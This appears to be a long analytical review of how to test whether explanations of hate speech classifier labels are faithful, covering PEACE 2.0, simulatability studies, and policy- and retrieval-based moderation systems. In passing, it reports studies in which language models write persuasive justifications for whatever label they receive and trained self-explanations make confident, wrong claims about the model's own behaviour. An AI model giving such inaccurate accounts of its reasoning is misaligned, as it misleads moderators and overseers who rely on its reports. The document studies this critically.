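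An explainer can pass the insertion test by guessing, without any information about the classifier. Suppose the classifier labels "I live with two students" as harmless and "I live with two Muslim students" as hateful. An explainer that has to justify "hateful" will almost certainly mention the word "Muslim", because the post offers little else to object to. As a control, the tester could insert words that don't change the label, such as "Dutch", and tell the explainer that the post is hateful anyway. If the explainer mentions those words just as often, passing the test is not evidence that its explanations reflect the classifier.

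The reconstruction test can also give a false pass. For example, an explanation might say that the post "Muslims are a disease in this town" compares Muslims to a disease. A tester might then rebuild the input as "Muslims are like a disease." A classifier that reacts to group names would flag this sentence because of the word "Muslims", so the explanation would pass although it gives the wrong reason. "They are like a disease" would be a better test because it keeps the stated reason and removes the group's name.

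Parcalabescu and Frank propose a different measure, which compares how much each input word contributes to a model's answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. A developer could adapt it to PEACE 2.0 by comparing the words that influenced BERT's classification with those that influenced the explainer's text. A mismatch would be a useful warning that the explanation may not reflect how BERT classified the text. The explanation would be more useful if the words matched, even though the match would be a coincidence.

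### Swapping the label

A label-swap test shows how much the explainer depends on the label. The tester runs the explainer twice on the same post, with the same passages and probability, and changes only the label. The classifier doesn't have to run.

For the post about the swimming pool, the explainer might justify "hateful, 0.81" by writing that the message portrays Muslims as imposing their customs on others. It might justify "not hateful, 0.81" by writing that the message complains about opening hours and insults nobody. To score the test, the tester could remove any direct statement of the label and ask readers which label each text defends. The result could take several forms:

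| What the explainer does | What it means for a moderator |
|---|---|
| Defends whichever label it receives | The existence of a justification is no evidence that the label is right |
| Defends the same label both times | The explainer is giving its own verdict and ignoring the classifier's |
| Defends correct labels and objects to wrong ones | An objection is a good reason to check the post again |

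The first result is a real possibility, since even GPT-3 could write persuasive explanations for wrong labels. The third would be the most useful, but an objection is still the explainer's opinion of the post and doesn't show why the classifier made the mistake.

In one design that Atanasova and colleagues tested, a model writes an explanation for every possible label, and a second model chooses the label whose explanation makes it seem most probable. PEACE 2.0 writes only one explanation, after the classifier has decided, so readers can't see how strong the case for the other label would have been.

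A tester could also change the probability from 0.95 to 0.55 and keep the label. The probability is the only sign of uncertainty that the explainer receives, so if both explanations sound equally certain, the reader can't tell that the second prediction is less certain.

### A score for hate speech explanations

Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, score explanations of hate speech labels by averaging the results of four checks. They had seven language models label posts from six datasets in English, Chinese and Korean, and explain each label.

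| Component | How the program calculates it |
|---|---|
| Hate-type check | 1 if the explanation states a conclusion, such as "text is hateful"; otherwise 0 |
| Quotation faithfulness | For "hateful" labels, the change in the model's probability when the program masks the words quoted from the post; for "not hateful" labels, 1 minus that change |
| Target-group identification | 1 if the explanation names a group on a list of protected groups; otherwise 0 |
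| Consistency check | For "hateful" labels, 1 if quotation faithfulness is at least 0.3 and the explanation names a group; otherwise 0 |

Only quotation faithfulness requires running the model again, so it is the only component that directly tests what influenced the model's output. The consistency check partly depends on quotation faithfulness. The other two components use only the text of the explanation.

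A model can score well on some components and poorly on others. On the HateCheck dataset, Mistral-7B labeled 85 percent of posts correctly and always stated a conclusion, but scored only 0.16 for quotation faithfulness. LLaMA-8B labeled 93 percent correctly and scored 0.75. GPT-4o had the highest overall score on every dataset, between 0.83 and 0.94.

Hu and Lee also asked three annotators to judge 600 of GPT-4o's explanations. The annotators agreed with the program about as well as with each other on whether the quoted words influenced the prediction. But they judged this by reading, so their agreement is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

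A developer could apply the score to BERT by masking the words that the explainer quotes and running the classifier again. But the method as published could miss a classifier's reliance on group names. The program treats words that appear in both the post and the explanation as quotations, so if the explanation is that the post compares Muslims to a disease, the program masks both "Muslims" and "disease". If the probability then falls from 0.95 to 0.10 both for a classifier that reacts to the group name and for one that reacts to the insult, the explanation gets the same overall score, (1 + 0.85 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.96. Masking each word separately would distinguish the two classifiers.

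The published formulas also work poorly for harmless posts. An explanation of a "not hateful" label scores well on quotation faithfulness if the quoted words had little effect, but it passes the consistency check only if that same score is below 0.3.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Simulatability is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's output on other inputs. The observer can be a person or another language model. Some predictions are easy without any explanation, so researchers compare two observers who both see the original input and output, only one of whom also gets the explanation:

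gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

normalized gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without it)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 85 percent, the gain is 5 points and the normalized gain is 25 percent, because errors fell by a quarter.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations from 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, help others predict the models' answers. They turned rows from seven datasets into short descriptions, such as a patient's age, symptoms and test results. Each model made a prediction, such as whether the patient had heart disease, and explained it. Five other language models then predicted its answer for another real case that differed in at most two features. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations raised the five models' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized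 gain of 11.0 to 36.5 percent.

Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men when swerving would have killed four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The test most relevant to PEACE 2.0 replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain was between 30.2 and 35.9 percent with the models' own explanations, and between 28.0 and 33.2 percent with the replacements. The models' own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 points, depending on the model family. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that other models lack.

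The outside explainers knew only the input and the answer, yet their explanations produced most of the gain. This is consistent with the argument that such an explanation can't add information about the model, because it can still help observers use the information they have, for instance by pointing out which symptoms usually matter for heart disease. That is more likely to work when the explainer and the model are both large language models trained on similar text than when the model is a BERT classifier that reacts to group names.

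### People, formats and stronger observers

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people and language models to predict a model's answers to yes-or-no questions after seeing its answer to a similar question. Explanations raised the average accuracy of a weaker language model by 30 to 32 points and that of a stronger one by 15 to 16 points. The 28 people's accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

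The language models were also poor substitutes for human observers. When predicting GPT-4's answers, the two groups made the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin flips. A developer who tests explanations only on language models could greatly overestimate how much the explanations help moderators.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Some explanations were verbalized attributions, in which a program inserts the most influential parts of the input into a fixed sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences." Others came from the models themselves. The table shows how much each kind raised the share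 of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and tokens, in a template | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Most influential tokens alone, in a template | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Influential parts, rephrased by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's explanation after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
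| The model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Rephrasing made the attributions more fluent but much less useful than the sentence template. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, although much of its benefit wasn't specific to the model that produced it. Llama-3's reasoning raised the observer's accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama-3 and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models.

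In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behavior in a wide range of chatbot conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 responses. When an AI agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

The researchers trained two Qwen models on thousands of such findings to explain their own behavior, then showed the explanations to five observer language models of varying strength. Before training, the explanations did not affect the observers' predictions. After training, they helped the weakest observers and made the strongest ones less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to confident, specific claims that were often wrong. In a related test, a user stated an opinion about a moral dilemma before the smaller Qwen model gave its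 verdict. The trained model attributed its verdict to the opinion in 84 percent of cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and 82 percent of cases where it hadn't.

### Why the results disagree

The studies gave their observers quite different tasks.

| Study | What the observer predicted | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Predictions about cases from tables | Accuracy rose by 4 to 11 points |
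| Hong and Roth, first study | Answers to yes-or-no questions | Rose by 15 to 32 points for language models and 2 for people |
| Hong and Roth, second study | Answers to questions about a passage | From a fall of 1 point to a rise of 24, depending on format |
| Karvonen and colleagues, trained explanations | Whether an edit would change unexpected behavior | Rose for weak observers and fell for strong ones |

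Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the observers. A strong observer can already predict many answers, so a good explanation improves its accuracy less, and a bad one can reduce it more. Scoring also matters. In the first study by Hong and Roth, the weaker observer's accuracy without explanations was 40.5 percent on one set of yes-or-no questions, which is worse than chance. The observer could decline to guess, and this probably counted as an error. If so, some of the large gains came from explanations that led it to guess instead of declining.

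The studies also used different test inputs. When only two features of a patient change, an explanation that names the decisive feature almost reveals the answer. Karvonen and colleagues looked for behavior that was hard to predict, where a plausible explanation is more likely to be wrong. Even within the first study by Hong and Roth, the effect on people ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6, depending on how they altered the questions.

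None of these simulatability studies tested a hate speech classifier. Hu and Lee studied hate speech, but their models explained their own labels, and no observer had to predict what the models would do next. Damo and colleagues evaluated PEACE 2.0 with reader ratings and comparisons between texts, which don't show whether a moderator could predict its labels.

### A protocol for BERT with a separate explainer

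A developer could run such a test as follows:

1. Choose posts that the classifier has labeled, including false alarms, missed hate speech and implicit hate.
2. Write several natural variations of each post and run the classifier on them. Keep a mix of variations that change the label and variations that don't, so that always guessing "same label" doesn't work.
3. Show moderators the original post, the label and the probability. Randomly assign each moderator to see no explanation, text written without retrieval, text written with retrieved evidence, or verbalized attributions.
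4. Ask them to predict the classifier's label for each variation and say how confident they are.

BERT suits this kind of test better than a chatbot because it normally gives the same output every time it runs on the same post. A wrong prediction is therefore unlikely to come from random variation in the model.

Take "Muslims are a disease in this town" again. These invented variations would separate a classifier that reacts to the group name from one that reacts to the word "disease":

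| Variation | Group-name classifier | Insult classifier |
|---|---|---|
| "Immigrants are a disease in this town" | Not hateful | Hateful |
| "I live with two Muslims" | Hateful | Not hateful |
| "Muslims opened a bakery in this town" | Hateful | Not hateful |
| "Heart disease is common in this town" | Not hateful | Hateful |

A moderator who reads that the post "compares Muslims to a disease" would probably expect the classifier to flag only the first variation. The moderator would be right about three of the four variations with the insult classifier, but only one with the group-name classifier.

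A verbalized attribution for the group-name classifier might read: "Removing 'Muslims' lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.20. Removing 'disease' lowers it to 0.91." A moderator with this information could get all four right. The explanation should include the size of each effect, since a bare list of influential tokens didn't help in the study of question answering. A fixed template would be safer than asking a language model to rephrase the scores.

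The results below are invented to show how to read such a test. Suppose the test has 800 variations, and in 200 of them the classifier reacts to a group's name in a way a sensible reader wouldn't expect.

| What moderators saw | Correct on 600 ordinary variations | Correct on 200 surprising variations | Correct overall | Normalized gain | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and probability only | 480 (80%) | 80 (40%) | 70% | – | 3.2 |
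| Plus text without retrieval | 498 (83%) | 70 (35%) | 71% | 3% | 4.0 |
| Plus text with retrieved evidence | 504 (84%) | 60 (30%) | 70.5% | 2% | 4.4 |
| Plus verbalized attributions | 492 (82%) | 140 (70%) | 79% | 30% | 3.8 |

Retrieved evidence makes almost no difference to moderators' overall accuracy, but it makes them the most confident and the least accurate on the surprising variations. These include the false alarms moderators most need to anticipate, so the developer should report results for the surprising variations separately.

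With 800 predictions per group, a difference of one point could easily be due to chance. If the predictions were independent, the margin of error would be about 4.5 points. The real margin would be wider because several predictions come from the same moderator or concern the same original post.

The attributions also need a control, since they might help only by reminding moderators that classifiers often react to group names. A fifth group could see attributions from a different BERT classifier that gave the same labels to the original posts. If these helped just as much, the benefit would come from the general reminder rather than from information about the classifier under test.

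### Letting the explainer query the classifier

The explainer could also send edited versions of the post to the classifier and write its explanation from the results. For the post about Muslims, it might replace "Muslims" with "Immigrants", replace "disease" with "blessing", and try a harmless sentence about Muslims. The group-name and insult classifiers would return different results, so the explainer would no longer receive the same information for both.

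Karvonen and colleagues built an investigating agent that works in much this way. It runs 5 to 15 edits for each behavior and measures how often the behavior occurs after each one. Their main evaluation used 30 responses per edit because a chatbot's responses vary. A complete investigation cost about $1 to $2. BERT needs only one run per edit, which takes a fraction of a second, so most of the cost would come from the language model that chooses the edits and writes the text.

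Another of their experiments suggests that an outside explainer can learn a lot this way. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 24,000 examples of how edits had changed the behavior of one of the two models. The second model learned to predict the effects of new edits as well as the first did. Mayne and colleagues found an advantage for self-explanation, but their outside explainers had no such record of the model's behavior.

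An explainer with access to the classifier can still give an unfaithful explanation. It might test only the reasons it already suspects, or conclude from two edits that the classifier "responds to dehumanizing language" when it responds to a single word. Karvonen and colleagues treat their agent's written explanations as possibly wrong and use only the measured results of the edits to score predictions. A moderation tool could follow their example by showing each edited post and the classifier's probability for it next to the explanation. To check whether the explainer uses the results, the developer could also give it false ones and see whether its explanation changes.

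To measure simulatability fairly, the developer would have to hide the test variations from the explainer, which could otherwise report the classifier's answers. This restriction makes no sense in everyday use, where a moderator who wants to know whether the classifier would flag "I live with two Muslims" can run it on that sentence.

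## Systems in which the retrieved text helps decide the label

Some systems give the retrieved text to the model that assigns the label, so replacing the documents can change the label. Retrieval can correct a wrong label this way, but a misleading document can also cause one. PEACE 2.0, by contrast, retrieves documents to explain a label that its classifier assigned without them.

### Labeling a post against a written policy

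The Contextual Policy Engine comes from the company Contextual AI and is the subject of *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025). It doesn't judge whether a post is hateful in general, only whether it violates a particular written policy. The process has three steps:

1. The company's safety experts write a detailed policy. It lists the protected groups and defines types of hate, such as dehumanization and incitement, with explanations and borderline examples.
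2. When a post comes in, a search program retrieves the most relevant passages of the policy.
3. A language model reads the post and the passages, and labels the post "Within Policy" or "Out of Policy". It also names the type of hate and the target, and writes an explanation.

For the test sentence "Muslims belong in a zoo", the system returned the label "Out of Policy", with dehumanization as the type of hate. Its explanation was that the sentence compares Muslims to animals, that the policy defines such comparisons as a denial of human dignity, and that Muslims are a protected group. The explanation includes both a criterion and an argument that the sentence meets it.

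Willats and colleagues tested the system on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short sentences written to expose common errors. Some are harmless, but classifiers tend to flag them, such as replies that condemn hate speech. The system's F1 score was 0.988. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.996 when the researchers counted only its hate categories. The best scores for Meta's LlamaGuard and Google's Perspective were 0.936 and 0.864.

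The comparison didn't include a BERT classifier, but Girón and colleagues tested three on HateCheck, each trained on a different dataset. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen hateful sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The three scored between 0.60 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. AUC and F1 aren't directly comparable, but BERT clearly performs poorly on these sentences.

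The published error counts for the Contextual Policy Engine are inconsistent. It correctly flagged 2,529 of the 2,563 hateful sentences, so it should have missed 34. However, the results table appears to list 171 misses, and the reported recall (the share of hateful sentences caught) of 0.993 implies 17. The table's four counts total 3,865 with 171 misses or 3,711 with 17, and neither total matches the size of the dataset. With 34 misses, F1 would be 0.985, so the discrepancy hardly affects the main result.

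A bigger reason for caution is that all four authors work for Contextual AI. One of them, Bertie Vidgen, also helped create HateCheck, so the policy may suit this test unusually well. The team did not evaluate the explanations, leaving that for future research.

### Editing the policy and watching the labels

The researchers next expanded the policy's list to include three groups that hate speech rules often leave out: Trump voters, homeless people and furries (fans of animal characters with human traits). They used HateCheck's templates to create 354 hateful and 106 harmless sentences about each group. The system's F1 on these sentences was 0.972.

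This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers didn't test the same sentences before changing the policy. The language model might have flagged many of the attacks anyway. OpenAI's service scored 0.968 in its default setting. Most of the sentences were hateful, so even a system that flagged everything would have scored 0.87.

The next experiment did include a before-and-after comparison. The researchers removed one group at a time from the list of protected groups and reran the system. Attacks on the removed group should then have counted as within policy.

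| Group removed | Attacks flagged while the group was protected | Attacks flagged after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Trump voters | 333 of 354 | At most 13 of 354 |
| Furries | 349 of 354 | At most 4 of 354 |
| Homeless people | 350 of 354 | At most 7 of 354 |

(The last column gives upper limits because the published figures combine the attacks with the harmless sentences about the same group.)

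Changing only the policy, while keeping the same sentences and language model, reduced the share of flagged attacks from 94 percent to under 4 percent. Random variation between runs couldn't plausibly explain a drop that large, so this is causal evidence that the policy affects what gets flagged.

The edits also changed results for groups they didn't target. Removing furries from the list reduced the number of flagged attacks on Trump voters from 333 to 306, and removing homeless people reduced it to 301. Willats and colleagues suspect that definitions or terms in the policy overlap. A platform that changes one line of its policy should therefore retest the other groups as well.

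Changing the instructions doesn't always change the labels this much. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two models increasingly detailed policy instructions for labeling posts from the social network Bluesky. Most labels stayed the same, and those that changed mostly moved between related categories, such as "rude" and "threat". The study interprets this as a sign that the models handle extra detail sensibly, but the labels would also stay the same if the models mostly ignored the instructions and relied on their training. A good test of the instructions' influence would use edits that ought to reverse the label, such as removing a protected group from the policy.

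A test that swaps in a policy with different rules needs a control in which the policy's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. If the reworded policy changes as many labels as the one with different rules, the model is reacting to the wording. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which small changes to a prompt's wording made moderation labels inconsistent. The CoPE model is a 9-billion-parameter language model built to label posts against whatever policy it receives. Its training includes contradictory examples, which are meant to teach it to apply the policy it is given instead of memorizing a single one.

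### Why policy edits don't verify each explanation

Removing a group tests only whether the list of protected groups affects the label. The explanation for "Muslims belong in a zoo" also depends on the policy's definition of dehumanization. To test whether the definition affects the label, someone would have to delete it, keep Muslims on the list and run the system again.

If deleting the definition changed the label, the definition must have mattered. An unchanged label would be ambiguous, because the model might have ignored the definition, or another rule, such as a ban on degrading comparisons, might also cover the sentence. The tester could delete both rules, but a detailed policy may contain several overlapping rules.

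The experiment also can't show whether a model compares each sentence with the policy's definitions or flags anything negative about a listed group. Either kind of model would stop flagging attacks on Trump voters once the policy no longer listed them, and both could write the same explanation. The harmless sentences help to tell them apart. With all three groups protected, the system wrongly flagged 16 of the 106 harmless sentences about Trump voters, 10 of those about furries and 3 of those about homeless people. It didn't flag every mention of a listed group, but it may have applied the definitions less carefully for some groups than for others.

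In the published example, the label comes first and the explanation last. Language models generate text from beginning to end, so if the system produces its output in this order, it generates the label before the reasons. The retrieved passages may have influenced both, but the reasons could still be a rationalization of the label. A citation is faithful only if the passage helped cause the particular statement that cites it, and changes in labels across hundreds of posts can't establish that.

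Even so, with this design a moderator who doubts that a rule mattered can delete it and see whether the label changes, which isn't possible with PEACE 2.0.

### A vocabulary of derogatory terms

Explain the Flag retrieves dictionary-style entries instead of policy passages. Liartis and colleagues collected derogatory terms from Wiktionary and had a language model describe each term's offensive and harmless meanings. The resulting vocabularies have 3,904 entries in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek. Two legal experts reviewed all the Greek entries and a tenth of the others.

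The system checks each post in two ways. In the first, a program looks for terms from the vocabulary. If it finds one, a language model reads the post and the term's entry and decides whether the term is hateful there. In the second, the language model judges the whole post without the vocabulary. The system flags the post if either check finds it hateful, and merges the explanations if both do.

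The team tested the system on tweets that three people had each labeled. For each language, it used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and a much smaller language model based on Llama. The table compares the second check alone with the full system. It also shows the average ratings that the 18 people who had labeled the tweets gave the full system's explanations.

| Language and model | F1 without vocabulary | F1 with vocabulary | Content of explanations (1 to 5) | Fluency (1 to 5) |
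|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Claude | 0.84 | 0.90 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| English, Llama-based | 0.82 | 0.82 | 3.92 | 4.59 |
| French, Claude | 0.91 | 0.93 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| French, Llama-based | 0.67 | 0.81 | 4.40 | 4.66 |
| Greek, Claude | 0.81 | 0.83 | 3.35 | 4.12 |
| Greek, Llama-based | 0.80 | 0.84 | 3.19 | 4.04 |

The vocabulary helped the small French model most, raising the share of hateful tweets it caught from 53 to 73 percent. Since either check is enough to flag a post, the vocabulary can catch hate speech that the second check misses, but it can't correct the second check's false alarms. With the small English model, new false alarms canceled out the benefit.

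Part of the improvement may come from the instructions. The prompt for the second check excludes slurs that don't target a person or group, although the team's own definition includes some derogatory terms that aren't aimed at anyone. Liartis and colleagues also asked the model to look for such terms without giving it the vocabulary. They report, without giving figures, that this helped slightly but didn't match the full system.

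Liartis and colleagues observed that explanations of misclassified posts tended to add information to justify the label, some of it irrelevant. Irrelevant information was also the most common complaint about low-rated explanations in English and Greek, making up 53 to 69 percent of complaints, depending on the language and model. The team suggests that Greek explanations were rated lower partly because there were more false alarms in Greek. False alarms can't be the whole reason, because 82 percent of the tweets that the Llama-based models flagged were hateful in both languages, yet the content ratings were 3.92 in English and 3.19 in Greek.

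The team doesn't report ratings for explanations written without the vocabulary, so it is unclear whether the entries improved the explanations. The team also prompts the model to reuse the entry's phrasing, so a close match between the entry and the explanation isn't evidence that the entry influenced the decision.

Implicit hate speech is a harder problem for this design. The post about the swimming pool contains no derogatory term, so the first check would find nothing to look up. The label and explanation would then depend entirely on what the language model learned in training.

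### Combining BERT with retrieved posts

In *WATCHED* (Piot, Sánchez and Parapar, 2025), a language model assigns the final label. It can first run a fine-tuned BERT classifier called MetaHateBERT, retrieve the five most similar posts from a database of about 1.16 million labeled ones, look up slang in Urban Dictionary, and prompt a second language model to reason about the post. The researchers removed these tools one at a time and measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts.

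| Version | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.914 |
| Without the second language model | 0.885 |
| MetaHateBERT alone | 0.880 |
| Without Urban Dictionary | 0.875 |
| Without similar posts | 0.873 |
| Without MetaHateBERT | 0.857 |
| Without any tools | 0.805 |

On the 2,001 test posts, the full system made about 167 errors and MetaHateBERT alone made about 234. Without the retrieved posts, the system did no better than MetaHateBERT. However, the test posts came from the same collection as the database, so retrieval may help less with posts from other sources.

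Like the results for the policy edits, these results describe a tool's average effect, not its effect on a particular label. The language model looked up similar posts for only about 70 percent of inputs, so retrieved posts couldn't have affected the labels of the rest. A moderator therefore needs to see which tools the system used for a given post.

The language model called MetaHateBERT for 95 percent of inputs, but it received only the label and a confidence score. Like the explainer in PEACE 2.0, it therefore had no information about what led the classifier to its label.

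WATCHED also retrieves passages from platform rules and UN definitions, but like PEACE 2.0, it does so only after choosing the label. In one example, it supports a "hateful" label for an anti-immigrant post by citing the ban on incitement in an international human rights treaty. The web address shown as the source appears to combine the UN's domain with the path of a policy page on X. A moderator would need to know that the similar posts may have influenced the label but the quoted rule could not have.

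Moderators can mark each label as right or wrong, and the system then adds the post to its database with the corrected or confirmed label. This lets it adapt without retraining. But if a convincing explanation leads a moderator to confirm a false alarm, the system adds the mislabeled post to the evidence for later decisions.

HS-RAG, described in *RAG and Recall* (Mnassri, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025), retrieves labeled posts and Wikipedia articles and gives them to Llama 3 8B. The model is instructed to answer with a single word, "Hateful" or "Non-hateful", so it gives no written explanation, but a moderator could still inspect the retrieved texts. The table gives weighted F1, which counts the more common label more heavily.

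| Language | Llama without training or retrieval | HS-RAG | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| French | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Arabic | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

HS-RAG did much better than the untrained version, but the comparison probably overstates the effect of retrieval. The untrained version appears to have been Llama with a new output layer and no instructions, which would make its labels close to arbitrary. A fairer test would have run the same prompt with and without the retrieved texts. The Arabic scores are also misleading, because the fine-tuned model labeled almost every Arabic post harmless. Its F1 for hateful posts was 0, and HS-RAG's was only 0.18.

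A second version saves time by reusing the answer it gave to an earlier, very similar post. It reused answers for 28 percent of French posts, and F1 in French fell from 0.76 to 0.71. If the system copied the label of "I live with two Muslims" to the similarly worded "I live with too many Muslims", the evidence for that label would concern the first post.

If a system retrieves labeled examples, researchers can reverse those labels and see whether the system's own labels change, a test similar to editing a policy. Willats and colleagues report that researchers at Meta did this with an earlier system, Class-RAG, and that its labels flipped.

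### Building the label from a checklist

xList-Hate doesn't search for anything when a post comes in. Girón and colleagues instead turned definitions from international organizations and platforms into ten yes-or-no questions. The questions ask, for example, whether the post contains a slur, dehumanizes a group, or quotes someone else's hateful words without endorsing them. A language model answers each question separately, so that one answer can't influence another. A decision tree, a fixed sequence of simple rules learned from labeled posts, then turns the answers into a label.

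One post said "women ain't shit". The language model answered that this was a slur, that the writer endorsed it, and that it was dehumanizing, but that it made no threat and didn't blame women for social problems. Of the training posts with the same five answers, 60 percent were labeled "hateful", so the tree chose that label.

This path is a faithful account of how the answers produced the label. Ten yes-or-no answers have only 1,024 possible combinations, so a reviewer could list the label for every one, which is not possible with BERT's 768-number summary of a post.

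The path doesn't explain how the language model reached its answers, though. Calling "ain't shit" a slur is debatable, and the model might be more likely to find dehumanization when a post names Muslims than when it names women. A reviewer could test this by changing the group named in a post and checking which answers change.

A faithful path can also leave out part of the justification for a label. The UN definition requires hate speech to target people for who they are, and the first question on the checklist covers this. But the trees rarely used that question, probably because posts that dehumanize or threaten people usually have a target. The path for the post about women doesn't include the question.

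The table compares BERT with xList-Hate using Mistral 24B, a much larger language model. "Familiar" posts come from the same dataset as the training posts, and "other" is the average over four other datasets. The last column shows Mistral 24B fine-tuned directly, without the checklist. All scores are AUC.

| Training data | BERT, familiar | BERT, other | Checklist, familiar | Checklist, other | Fine-tuned Mistral, other |
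|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.869 | 0.742 | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.910 |
| HateXplain | 0.866 | 0.688 | 0.830 | 0.901 | 0.658 |
| Stormfront | 0.845 | 0.665 | 0.934 | 0.863 | 0.809 |

The checklist did much better than BERT on other datasets, where definitions and writing styles differ. Some of this advantage comes from the larger model, since fine-tuned Mistral also beat BERT in two of the three cases. With a language model of 1 billion parameters, the checklist did worse than BERT in all three cases.

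### Cost, accuracy and ease of audit

| System | What helps decide the label | Time per post | Accuracy compared with a fine-tuned classifier | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | The post | Under 0.1 seconds | – | How the output changes when the post changes |
| Contextual Policy Engine | Policy passages | Not reported | No direct comparison | Whether labels follow edits to the policy |
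| Explain the Flag | Vocabulary entries, when a term matches | Not reported | No direct comparison | Which terms matched and what their entries contain |
| WATCHED | BERT's output, labeled posts and slang definitions | About 30 seconds for the second language model alone | Better than BERT on similar data | Which tools the system used and what they returned |
| HS-RAG | Labeled posts and Wikipedia articles | Not reported | Worse than fine-tuned Llama in English and French | The retrieved texts |
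| xList-Hate | Answers to ten questions | 0.2 to 2.7 seconds | Much better than BERT on unfamiliar data, with a large enough model | Each answer and the full set of rules |

The times were measured on different hardware, so only the large differences are meaningful. At 30 seconds per post, a platform with a million posts a day would need about 350 machines running around the clock, compared with one or two for BERT. Judging posts against a policy can be much faster. CoPE does it in less than 0.2 seconds per post, according to a paper by Chakrabarti and colleagues. The paper's lead authors work for the company behind CoPE.

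BERT requires the most work when the rules change. To protect a new group, a platform has to collect labeled examples and retrain the classifier, whereas the Contextual Policy Engine needs only a new line in its policy. xList-Hate falls in between. After changing a question, the developers have to generate new answers for the training posts and rebuild the tree, which takes hours of computation but requires no new labels unless the definition of hate speech also changes.

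A platform could combine the two approaches by running BERT on every post and sending only the flagged ones to a slower system. If BERT flagged 2 percent of a million posts a day, a 30-second check of each would need about seven machines. The slower system could catch false alarms, but it would not receive the hate speech that BERT had labeled harmless, including much of the implicit hate. To find those posts, the platform would also have to send the slower system a random sample of posts that BERT did not flag.

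## What becomes transparent, and to whom

Damo and colleagues conclude that the explanations in PEACE 2.0 make the classification of abusive language more transparent. Whether they do depends on what the reader needs to know, which differs among four kinds of reader.

| Reader | What the reader needs to know | What a justification from retrieved evidence supplies |
|---|---|---|
| User contesting a removal | Which rule the post allegedly broke and why, whether a person or a program decided, and how to appeal | A reason to dispute, but usually not the platform's rule |
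| Moderator reviewing a flag | What the post means, what the policy says about it, and how far to trust the flag | Background on the post's meaning |
| Developer looking for errors | Which features of a post change the classifier's output | Nothing about the classifier, though the passages can reveal faults in the search |
| Auditor looking for bias | How error rates differ between groups across many posts | Nothing |

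### One false alarm, four readers

Suppose a platform uses a tool like PEACE 2.0. Its classifier labels the post "I live with two Muslims" as hateful, with a score of 0.81, because it names a group. The explainer generates this text: "This message singles people out by their religion. Surveys show that many Muslims in the EU face harassment."

If the platform removes the post, the explanation at least gives the user a claim to dispute. They can reply that mentioning their roommates' religion attacks nobody. That may be enough to win an appeal, which depends on whether the post breaks a rule, not on why the classifier flagged it. But the explanation doesn't name a rule, and it misleads the user about what to change. They might rewrite the post as "I love living with two Muslims", which the classifier would probably flag too. A user who knew that the group's name had triggered the label could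 object to the pattern of removals instead of defending one post at a time.

If a moderator reviews the post first, the explanation gives them a reason to uphold a wrong label, and people can find such reasons convincing. Two numbers would be more useful: the probability the classifier returns when the word "Muslims" is removed from the post, and the share of its flags on similar posts that moderators later overturned. The platform can get both from the classifier and its own records, without using any human rights documents.

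A developer can replace "Muslims" with "students", run the classifier again and see the predicted probability of hate speech fall. Sorting a thousand false alarms by the reasons given in their explanations would instead summarize what the language model generated, not why the classifier made those errors. The retrieved passages could still reveal a fault in the search, which returned reports on harassment for a harmless post.

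The auditor can't learn much from any single post. Suppose users write a million harmless posts, 10,000 of which mention Muslims. The classifier wrongly flags 30 percent of the posts that mention Muslims (3,000) and 0.5 percent of the rest (4,950). Its overall error rate on harmless posts is 0.8 percent, but posts that mention Muslims make up 38 percent of the false alarms and only 1 percent of the harmless posts. Each of the 3,000 explanations could cite an accurate report, and an auditor who read them one by one might never notice the pattern.

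### What helps moderators

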